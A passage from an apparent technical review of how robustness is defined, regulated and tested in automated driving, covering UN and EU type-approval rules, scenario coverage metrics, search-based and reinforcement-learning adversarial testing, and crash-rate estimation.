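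Other papers say that people disagree about what robustness means but don't measure the disagreement. The 2024 paper on S-RAF, a scoring framework from a team led by Oxford researchers, reports no interviews. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) attributes poor collaboration between data scientists and engineers to a lack of standard terms, but this claim is background to its survey, which isn't specifically about cars. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to judge requirements for robustness audits, not competing definitions. In 2022, Tocchetti and colleagues called for research into how practitioners handle robustness.

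No published study appears to have measured the disagreement directly. A researcher could easily do so by showing the two runs at the pedestrian crossing to engineers from different departments and asking each whether the car is robust. Until someone does, the evidence for any cause of the disagreement comes from studies of other questions.

### Architecture and sensors

A system's architecture limits what a tester can measure, since an end-to-end system may not show which objects it has detected. In Liao and colleagues' survey, no participant who tested end-to-end systems reported white-box testing, which requires full access to a system's internal workings. An engineer who works on perception may therefore use "robust" to mean stable detections, while one who works on an end-to-end system has to use it to mean stable driving.

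This is only part of the explanation. Even the practitioners surveyed by Lou and colleagues in 2022, most of whom worked on modular systems, judged whole systems by measures such as consistency and latency as well as model accuracy. In the same study, none of the interviewees who distrusted end-to-end designs worked on one.

The two architectures are also becoming harder to tell apart. Waymo's large driving model has a component that outputs information about the objects around the car, and the company checks the system's decisions for safety while the car drives. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes an AI driving model paired with independent safety checks. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that adding data and hoping for the best isn't enough, and that an end-to-end system also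 needs a functionally safe architecture.

Waymo and Wayve both rely on large trained models, but Waymo writes mostly about risk and Wayve mostly about generalization. Their businesses probably explain this difference better than their architectures do. Waymo runs its own taxis and has to decide whether they are safe enough for each new city, while Wayve has to persuade many carmakers that one model will work in their cars.

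There is less evidence that the choice of sensors leads developers to define robustness differently. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 95% of systems used lidar and 93% used cameras, with similar figures in industry and academia, so sensors can't explain why those two groups differ. But sensors affect which disturbances are worth testing. A dirty lens matters less to a car that also has radar, which the survey's participants valued in bad weather. For a supplier such as Wayve, the sensors also vary, because each carmaker may install different ones. GAIA-3 has a separate mode for repeating a test with another vehicle's sensors.

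### Suppliers and carmakers

Carmakers buy many parts of a driving system from suppliers, who often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees said the supplier then presents the part along with the assumptions under which it is safe. They said the carmaker, which is responsible for the complete vehicle, analyzes the hazards of each driving function and gives the supplier requirements based on those hazards.

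The part and the vehicle can then get opposite results in the same test. Suppose that a camera network misses 1 in 100 pedestrians when the sun is low, and that a radar system misses 1 in 100 as well. If the two fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 times. The supplier may have to report that its network is not robust to glare, while the carmaker can say that the car is. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation fails if the same thing confuses both systems. This is why one interviewee wanted redundant systems to use different methods and, ideally, different training data.)

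One interviewee worked under functional safety rules that don't let a carmaker rely on GPS for safety. When asked for evidence, suppliers talked about how accurate GPS was, but none had produced a study showing that it met a required safety level. Another interviewee described how a requirement for the whole system is turned into one for the software, then into one for the people who label the training images, and said that something is easily lost at each step.

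This is the best supported of the proposed causes. *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah and Horkoff, 2021), which draws on ten other interviews, also points out that engineers may define a quality for the model, the data or the entire system. Still, the interviews show only that people apply requirements at different levels, not that suppliers and carmakers would define "robustness" differently if asked.

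### Professional background

Specialists learn the word "robustness" in different fields. Even within computer vision, as Tamponi and colleagues note, it has meant plain accuracy on new test images, performance in a new domain, and resistance to attacks. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary drawn from a study of expert opinion on autonomous systems, covers natural shifts in the data, attacks and reproducible behavior in a single entry.

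The split between academics and industry is easiest to see in security. Nikhil Kapoor writes in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) that robustness to deliberate attacks may be more of a security issue than a safety issue, whereas robustness to weather and noise is highly relevant to safety. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 26% of the follow-up answers raised attacks, and 84% of those came from academics, who made up 59% of the sample. Industry participants were a minority of the sample but gave 53% of the answers that complained of too little variety in rare and extreme situations. Academics may worry more about attacks simply because they publish papers on them. To explain industry's lack of interest, one participant suggested that the security of these vehicles might not get enough attention until an accident happens.

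Functional safety engineers and machine learning engineers also think about requirements differently. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees complained that ISO 26262 doesn't provide for statistical statements about a product, because it requires the product to always be correct. A neural network can't meet such a requirement, and its developers are used to reporting averages. An engineer trained in functional safety may therefore expect a robust system to pass every listed case, while a machine learning engineer may accept a small drop in the average score.

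Another interviewee said the biggest clash was over ways of working, since control engineers want to test in a real vehicle and software companies start from data. Liao and colleagues found a similar split over end-to-end systems. Researchers often considered them simpler because they have no connections between modules, while people who deploy systems thought they could be harder in practice because nobody can easily see why the network made a decision.

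### Tools, secrecy and liability

Engineers can't test for some kinds of robustness without the right tools. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study saw promise in a method that automatically generates and varies traffic scenarios, but said their infrastructure couldn't yet support it. Many of their scenarios were recordings that they couldn't fully search or modify. A tester who can't change the speed in a scenario can't check whether a car that passes at 50 km/h also passes at 51.

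Tools may also help explain why 53% of industry practitioners in Liao and colleagues' survey focused on real-world testing, while 62% of academics used simulators. Liao and colleagues attribute this difference to the cost and danger of road tests, which few universities can afford. Testing mainly on roads limits what engineers can measure, but neither study shows that it changes what they mean by "robustness".

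Secrecy makes differences harder to notice. Confidentiality prevented Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees from revealing the target levels in their requirements. Two companies could therefore use identical definitions with very different tolerances, and outsiders could not tell. Copyright also limits access to the official definition. Tamponi and colleagues observe that the ISO/IEC standard on neural networks is not publicly available and that researchers often rely on other definitions as a result.

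Liability is a plausible cause, since plaintiffs could quote a company's precise promise of robustness against it in court after a crash. But none of the three practitioner studies reports evidence about this.

### What a shared definition would not settle

Some of these disagreements are only about words, and a table translating each developer's terms would resolve them. For example, Volkswagen and NVIDIA could run the same test with the same sensor disconnected and accept the same result, even though one calls it a test of robustness and the other a test of resilience.

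Developers would still disagree about which risks matter even if they all used the same terms. Song and colleagues showed their practitioners two methods for misleading an end-to-end system, both of which the research literature calls attacks. One puts a specially designed patch on a pedestrian's T-shirt, and the other alters pixels throughout a video. The practitioners found the T-shirt highly relevant because they had seen clothing colors cause a system to miss pedestrians, but they doubted that a real camera would ever record anything like the altered pixels. They also gave low priority to a method for finding situations in which several automated cars block each other, because a deadlock is less critical than a collision, though they thought deadlocks might matter more with larger numbers of vehicles.

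Schnitzer and colleagues make this kind of choice explicit. They divide a lack of robustness into weakness against attacks and against natural variation, then exclude attacks for their example system. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use must approve a written argument for the exclusion. A security engineer could accept their definition of robustness and still reject that argument.

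Developers who agree on the risks can also disagree about how much loss is acceptable. One practitioner in Liao and colleagues' survey warned that a system may have a low collision rate only because it often brakes hard, which annoys passengers and can cause rear-end crashes. Even with a shared definition of robustness, developers would have to decide how many needless stops to accept to prevent one collision, and what rate of deaths to allow. Topan and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatality in every 1 to 10 million hours of driving, depending on the region. They set a target about ten times stricter to allow for impaired drivers and other uncertainties, and acknowledge that the right figure is open to debate. A developer who leaves out that factor of ten could approve a car that NVIDIA's engineers would reject on the same evidence.

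## What governments require

Most of the newest rules for automated driving set an overall level of safety and leave the developer to prove that its system reaches it. They don't set a legal tolerance that could settle disputes like the one over NVIDIA's factor of ten. The European Union comes closest to requiring robustness by name, but its rules set no minimum level.

### The United Nations rules

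On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which apply the same technical requirements for automated driving under two different treaties. Both cover cars that drive themselves only in certain situations and then hand control back to a driver, as well as more highly automated cars (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

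The draft UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must also prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The draft did not express this standard as a single number, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

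The developer presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pedestrian crossing, a developer might claim that the car avoids pedestrians throughout its ODD, divide this into claims about clean lenses, dirty lenses and failed cameras, and attach test results to each. An assessor can then look for gaps, such as a claim about dirty lenses that was tested with only one pattern of dirt.

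*UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) points out that regulators don't accept simulation, track tests or road trials on their own. The evidence also has to cover normal, critical and failure scenarios within the operational design domain (ODD). A developer that includes rain in the ODD therefore needs evidence of how the car performs in rain, and one that excludes snow needs evidence that the car responds safely when it encounters snow.

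Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after sale, report safety-related incidents and failures, and install equipment that records what the system did. Crashes are a slow way to learn about safety, so the European Commission has looked for earlier warning signs. Its researchers tested simple measures on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

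Robustness is not one of the six pillars in Gardner's summary of the UN rules. However, UN News reports that when the UN commission that hosts the forum announced the rules, it said manufacturers must demonstrate "robust design". The phrase refers to good engineering in general, not to any particular disturbance. An assessor who wants to know about fog or a broken camera has to look under critical and failure scenarios.

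### Two treaties and two legal positions

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognize each other's approvals. It was still a draft in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 for every member that hasn't opted out. UN News had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

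GTR No. 26, a global regulation under a 1998 agreement, does not by itself bind manufacturers. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for it on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). Each party is now expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law. A party that finds it can't do so only has to explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

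### Why the EU's AI Act largely leaves cars out

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness and to make the systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It suggests backup systems as one way to do this.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, doesn't apply directly to a car that goes through type approval, the process in which a public authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Article 2(2) of the 2024 text exempts products that fall under certain older laws from nearly all of the Act. Section B of Annex I lists those laws, including the EU's two main regulations on vehicle approval, 2018/858 and 2019/2144.

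Article 15 can still affect cars indirectly. Under the Act, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules under Regulation 2019/2144. Its rules for automated driving were made under that regulation, but they date from 2022, two years before the Act. The Commission amended them in March 2026, and none of the six recitals giving its reasons mentions the AI Act.

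### What EU type approval requires

The rules that apply to cars are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

The regulation doesn't include robustness in its list of definitions, but it applies the word to at least four things: the operation of the car, the manufacturer's validation plans, the data and algorithms in a simulation, and the perception systems. For the car's operation, it counts temporarily limiting speed or stopping safely as part of a strategy for robust driving. So the car that slows down for a dirty lens would count as robust here, though not under a definition with speed as the target.

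Only the passage on perception amounts to a robustness requirement. It requires the manufacturer to demonstrate "adequate robustness" against malfunctioning sensor data and adverse environmental conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) limits the range of weather, but the passage doesn't specify what to measure or give any tolerance more precise than "adequate".

The regulation is much more exact about collisions with pedestrians. In town and on rural roads, a car traveling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car with the dirty lens that passed 0.6 meters from a pedestrian would satisfy the first rule, because it made no contact. A separate clause requires "appropriate distances" from other road users but gives no figure.

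For vehicles that cut in front of the car, the regulation uses an equation. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters its lane, is greater than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, β is the car's maximum braking, ρ is the time it needs to start braking, and τ is the time it needs to reach full braking. For an ordinary vehicle, the regulation sets β at 6 meters per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the result is 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, which can't brake as hard without making them fall, it is 3.63 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

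The car must meet these limits "independently of environmental conditions". This is close to a complete robustness claim, though the word doesn't appear. The target is to avoid a collision, the disturbance is any environmental condition in the ODD, and the tolerance is zero. On ice, where no car can brake at 6 meters per second squared, a developer can meet the limits only by making the car drive more slowly or by excluding ice from the ODD. A manufacturer may use different parameters, but it must document them and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

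The regulation treats faults separately. The approval authority checks how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in the signals a broken unit would produce. The system must respond safely to a minor fault. If a fault prevents it from driving, it must stop the car, normally braking no harder than 4 meters per second squared. The required response thus depends on the fault, as in the engineering definition of fault tolerance. The report template for these tests covers single failures, so a simultaneous camera and lidar failure could go unexamined unless the manufacturer's own analysis includes it.

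Some tests guard against excessive caution. The car must not brake harder than 5 meters per second squared for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Assessors also check that it doesn't block traffic by making too many emergency stops.

### How the EU judges overall risk

In its regulation, the EU compares the system with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. This is a weaker benchmark than the UN's competent and careful driver if the manual vehicles include those with drunk or distracted drivers. However, the EU also tells manufacturers to consider data on careful driving, where available, when they set acceptance criteria.

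The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of a criterion. That matches the safer end of the range Topan and colleagues gave for human drivers. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

The manufacturer must also show that the system doesn't increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario. This second condition addresses Koopman's example of a system that is safe on average but hits pedestrians in high-visibility vests, though only if someone thinks to include those pedestrians in the scenarios.

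Manufacturers can use simulation for situations that are hard to stage, provided they show the simulator is credible. They can't rely on it alone, because the authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature itself, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare the system for known test cases.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added stricter rules for valet parking. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Several of the tests use an object of that size, so an authority that accepted too large an object would weaken all of them.

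### Does approval settle the question?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026), a researcher at Lund University, argues that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about how a driving system will behave in open traffic. In his analysis, nobody can fully inspect or verify that behavior in a laboratory, so EU regulators limit where the system may drive, test its overall behavior in scenarios instead of the mechanisms inside it, and rely on road tests and surveillance after sale. He concludes that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after deployment, with the public as subjects in an experiment.

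The regulation supports much of this. A manufacturer that uses its own safety measures has to back them up with data from vehicles in service, which don't yet exist when the authority decides whether to grant approval. The authority can still watch a car stop for a pedestrian at 60 km/h, and it has to find the remaining risk acceptable before it approves the car. But it can't establish the death rate beforehand, as the figure of 34 years shows.

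Governments can still control the size of the experiment. Under the EU's scheme for small series, manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. Even driving nonstop, 1,500 cars would need more than two years to complete 30 million hours. The March 2026 amendment made unlimited numbers possible only for valet parking, where low speeds make a fatal error less likely. The EU regulation also requires the record of each incident to include the software version involved, so authorities can keep evidence from different versions separate.

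### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles, which are still in draft. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Gardner expects Britain to follow the UN's technical requirements and to add its own system for authorizing and licensing automated vehicles and supervising them in use. As of July 2026, much of the secondary legislation had not yet been made.

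US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal agency NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until 31 July 2027. The new guidance may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods, but developers would not be legally required to follow them. Incident reporting is mandatory, and NHTSA has asked to renew the requirement for three years in a shorter form. A consortium announced in July 2026 is supposed to help develop performance standards. California, which issues its own permits for driverless cars, introduced safety-case rules in April 2026.

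China's representative told UN experts in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A car that satisfies the GTR may therefore have to pass more tests in China.

| | Benchmark | Role of simulation | Disturbances and faults | Who judges |
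|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Competent and careful human driver | One of three kinds of evidence | Safe response in critical and failure scenarios | Approval authority, or the manufacturer in countries with self-certification |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Permitted, but not as the only evidence | "Adequate" robustness of perception, plus tests with simulated faults | Approval authority or its technical service |
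| Britain | Careful and competent human drivers | Likely to follow the UN rules | Likely to follow the UN rules | Government, through authorization |
| US federal rules | Voluntary guidance, under revision | Guidance only | Guidance only | Manufacturer, with federal oversight after incidents |

### The case for and against a legal threshold

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write a single robustness threshold into law. A tolerance that suits a parking system at 30 km/h would be little use on a motorway. They would also have to choose what to measure, and a rule about perception is hard to apply to an end-to-end system. Japan told the UN's experts in October 2026 that end-to-end systems raise particular problems, because their decisions are hard to interpret and reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. A rule about collisions applies to any architecture.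 The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft GTR's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

A limit on performance drop could also reward the wrong cars, since a system can be stable and still dangerous.

The main objection to outcome-based rules is that they let each developer choose its own standard. In May 2026, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" benchmark, and that they could either model a reference driver or define good driving behavior (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Under a later proposal, no single approach is presumed better (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

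Because of this freedom, two developers could apply the UN benchmark to the dirty lens and reach opposite conclusions. One could compare its car with a careful person looking through a dirty windshield, and conclude that 0.6 meters of clearance is as good as anyone could expect. The other could reject the same result because a careful person would have cleaned the windshield before driving.

Approval authorities are supposed to catch weak arguments, but the UN text doesn't always explain how. In September 2026 Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. Under mutual recognition, a lenient decision in one country can put a car on the roads of others. Outsiders may not be able to spot the leniency, because under EU rules the manufacturer keeps its detailed hazard analysis and validation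 results confidential and opens them only to inspection by the authority.

The British government and its vehicle approval agency have examined whether an authority could approve a supplier's driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model, but they warned that the requirements are difficult to divide between the system and the car, that companies might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

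The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that the law needs one threshold for everything. The EU's cut-in rule sets a required outcome with numerical criteria and applies in all environmental conditions, without prescribing any technology. Regulators could write similar rules for other common dangers. For the rest, they could require each developer to publish the disturbances it tested and the loss of performance it accepted, so that others could compare them. Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-testing program, already scores robustness in its own tests.

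The UN's experts are still working on both the "competent and careful" driver and end-to-end systems, which are on the agenda for their meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They plan at least two rounds of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the final drafts are due no later than January 2029.

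## Choosing the traffic scenarios

An operational design domain (ODD) such as "city streets in daylight, at up to 30 miles per hour" contains infinitely many traffic situations, and an assessor can run only a finite number of them. Which ones the assessor chooses matters because the same car can look safe on one list of tests and dangerous on another, even if the assessor scores every run correctly.

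### From a driving domain to a list of tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked through the whole process for roughly this ODD in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track.

The choice of scenarios began with a list of 14 things the car must be able to do, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in or a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. The list covers the types of collision that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

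Each item then became a logical scenario. The tester can't set the speed of a car that drives itself, so the cut-in scenario has two parameters: the distance between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. Liu and colleagues took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. For each combination, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared that with how hard human drivers brake when someone cuts in. They classed a case as high risk if fewer than 1% of drivers had braked that hard. They left out trivial cases and any case that required harder braking than human drivers had shown.

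There were 783 tests in total, including 36 cut-in tests. Each test ran three times, and Autoware failed an item if it had a collision in any run. It passed 6 of the 14 items. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit one in 79% of the runs without a crosswalk.

Leaving out impossible cases answers the objection that a crash no driver could avoid reveals nothing about the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise requires that the vehicle be able to handle every critical scenario, meaning one in which a collision or another serious failure is likely. But human braking is a debatable limit, because an automated car that reacts faster than people could avoid some of the excluded collisions, and this test would not measure that advantage.

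*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also warns against choosing routes at random, because random routes are unlikely to include enough roundabouts. Autoware failed both roundabout items and crashed in 46% of runs in which another vehicle merged into the roundabout ahead of it.

### Grids and pairs of values

Two parameters are easy to cover with a grid, but six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete scenarios. At three minutes each, they would take almost six years to run on one machine.

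Combinatorial testing reduces this number. The tester lists the parameters and their values, and an algorithm builds a small set of tests in which every pair of values from different parameters appears at least once. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six parameters, and each choice has 100 combinations of values, so the set must cover 1,500 pairs. Each test covers 15 pairs, so at least 100 tests are needed. A standard construction produces a set of 121, which takes about six hours to run.

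If the car crashes whenever it is going 60 km/h and the pedestrian is 15 meters away, one of the 121 tests will reveal it. The tests may miss a crash that also requires a particular walking speed, because they contain at most 2,420 of the 20,000 combinations of three values. Covering all 20,000 would take at least 1,000 tests.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a two-way or three-way test set with extra tests at the boundaries of the ranges. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how testers can also treat each value as an interval and draw an exact number from it, often according to how common that number is in real traffic.

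### What a coverage figure measures

Testers often report what share of possible scenarios they have covered, but this share depends on what they count. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) varied five parameters of a pedestrian or cyclist crossing, with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values. They ran just over 1,000 scenarios and reported 100% coverage. Their index counts each parameter separately, so it reaches 100% once every value has occurred, which could take only nine runs. The five parameters have 15,120 combinations, of which 1,000 runs can include at most 7%. Chandra Shekar and Arab also reported 87% coverage of the combinations they had identified as critical.

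*WM-Cov* (2026) addresses this weakness by adding pairs to the score:

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single values) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The five parameters above have 485 pairs of values in total, and nine runs can contain at most 90 of them. With α at 0.5, the nine runs that scored 100% would score at most 59%.

A tester can also count a scenario as covered if a similar one is in the test set. In *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided a cut-in scenario into a grid of 11,776 points and gave each of four methods 482 tests. Each test also covered neighboring points within a radius that was smaller where the situation was common or dangerous. The researchers then measured how accurately each set of tests located the boundary between crashing and not crashing.

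| Method | Coverage | Error in locating the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84.3% | 19% |
| Combinatorial testing | 86.5% | 14% |
| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 7% |
| Min and colleagues' method | 100% | 8% |

The researchers' own method adds tests until it has covered every point, so their choice of radius guaranteed its 100% coverage. The error in locating the boundary is more informative. Importance sampling, which concentrates on likely and dangerous cases, had the lowest error despite having the worst coverage.

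Coverage figures account only for parameters that someone has listed. *STADA* (2026) notes that earlier work defined the set of possible scenarios by features such as road structure or interactions between vehicles. A car that fails to recognize pedestrians in high-visibility vests could pass a test set that fully covers both features. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, existing ways of choosing parameters offer no systematic method for deciding what coverage is meaningful.

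### Scenarios from crash and traffic records

Assessors can take scenarios from recordings of real drives instead of inventing them. They reduce a large collection of drives to a short list of cases and weight each case by how much ordinary driving it represents.

In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes from a study of everyday driving at six US sites. They described each segment with 48 numbers, such as the car's lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle. An algorithm then picked 118 segments that differed as much as possible from one another and weighted them so together they resembled the whole collection. The weights were necessary because 77 of the 118 were more unusual than 99% of the collection.

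Qian and colleagues then estimated the crash risk of a system that fails 5 of the 118 cases. The risk was far below that of human drivers if the five were rare situations, such as bumpy driving with few vehicles nearby, but about 14 times the human risk if they were common ones. A pass rate of 113 out of 118 therefore means very little without the weights.

A set this small also gives imprecise results. When Qian and colleagues scored the human drivers, the result should have been 1 but was 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. A system with twice the human risk could therefore be hard to tell from one with the same risk.

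Recordings also limit which failures the test can detect. Qian and colleagues excluded crashes that involved no other moving vehicle, partly because they attributed these mainly to human errors such as distraction. A system that often drives into walls could therefore still do well on their scenarios.

### Searching for the smallest margin

An assessor who wants to find failures can use each result to choose the next test. Search methods need a logical scenario, the driving system and a number that shows how close each run came to failure, such as the signed safety margin ρ from temporal logic. The aim is to find

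the scenario s, among all permitted scenarios, with the smallest ρ(s).

The car in the earlier example is 25 meters from a crossing and needs half a second to react. At 50 km/h it has 0.3 seconds to spare, and at 60 km/h it is 0.2 seconds too late. A search would next try 55 km/h, where the car has 0.05 seconds to spare, and then 57.5 km/h, where it is too late. These four runs place the boundary between 55 and 57.5 km/h. A grid from 30 to 60 km/h in steps of 2.5 would need 13 runs to locate it as precisely.

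When scenarios have many parameters, the usual way to choose them imitates evolution. A program runs a group of scenarios, keeps those with the worst scores, makes small random changes to them and repeats. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used this method to test Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, by changing how other vehicles behaved. They counted collisions, getting stuck and failing to complete the route as hazardous. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 cases of hazardous behavior, which they traced to 15 root causes. After they changed the code for four of the causes, those problems disappeared.

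The search kept returning to situations in which Apollo was already doing badly, so 520 out of 20,635, or 2.5%, isn't a failure rate. The 15 causes are a better measure of what the search found than the 520 cases.

Kim and colleagues built their scenarios from Apollo's own code, which divides driving into 14 types of situation, such as following a lane or turning left at a traffic light. These scenarios help Apollo's developers, but it would be unfair to rank another company's car on them because they are designed around Apollo's weaknesses. Min and colleagues raise the same objection to search in general, since it produces different tests for each system.

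Search can also lead to unrealistic behavior. Naziri and Stocco tried to avoid this with a method called Foresee. It starts from runs the car passed, finds the moments when the car nearly crashed, and changes only the nearest road user's vehicle model or steering. Across 34,416 simulations in CARLA, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random, and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. Naziri and Stocco consider the changes realistic because they stay within the simulator's limits. However, they picked the new steering angle at random from CARLA's full range, which includes turns that hardly any driver would make in traffic.

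*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with rewarding a search program only for bad outcomes. The program may exploit a flaw in the simulator, or it may keep producing similar crashes. And if the search finds no failure, a different search or more runs might still find one.

### Training other road users to cause crashes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Testers can train such a program to control other vehicles by rewarding it when the car under test crashes. Training requires a traffic simulator and the driving system being tested, and produces an opponent that reacts to whatever the car does.

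Crashes are so rare that a network learning to cause them almost never earns a reward at first. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues had a network control the eight vehicles nearest to the self-driving car. Ordinary training failed, but the network learned to cause crashes after they discarded the time steps at which no crash was near, 99.3% of the total.

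An opponent trained this way may swerve into the car when no driver could avoid the collision. Xiao, Yan and colleagues check for this in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They replay each crash with the opponent's path unchanged, but replace the tested system with a model of a careful driver. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the system.

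The CARS paper compares its scenario generator with three others, using three models of a careful driver: one from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, one from Japan's carmakers, and RSS, a set of formal rules for safe distances. It also measures how often the opponent accelerates, brakes or turns in a physically implausible way.

| Generator | Avoidable (UN model) | Avoidable (Japanese model) | Avoidable (RSS) | Implausible motion |
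|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36% of time steps |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 13% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

A developer whose car crashed in a STRIVE scenario could fairly reply that a careful driver would usually have crashed too. For CARS, all three driver models avoided the collision in 73.8% of cases and none did in 2.2%, so blame depends on the choice of model in the remaining 24%.

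CARS remained effective against two driving programs it hadn't trained against, with 86% and 88% of crashes avoidable under the UN model. In German roundabouts the share fell to 57.5%. The careful drivers in these models can brake but not steer around a danger, so some of the roundabout crashes counted as unavoidable may have been avoidable. Xiao and colleagues tested only conflicts between a vehicle and a single opposing vehicle, so their results don't extend to pedestrians or to several opponents at once.

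### Estimating how often failures occur

None of the crashes that a trained opponent causes shows how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. The direct way to estimate this is to simulate ordinary traffic n times and count. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) writes the estimate as

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of I(x) over all n runs,

where I(x) is 1 if run x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. This is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but it is slow for a safe car.

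Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester needs p(x), the probability of a run in natural traffic, and q(x), its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate becomes

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of I(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all n runs.

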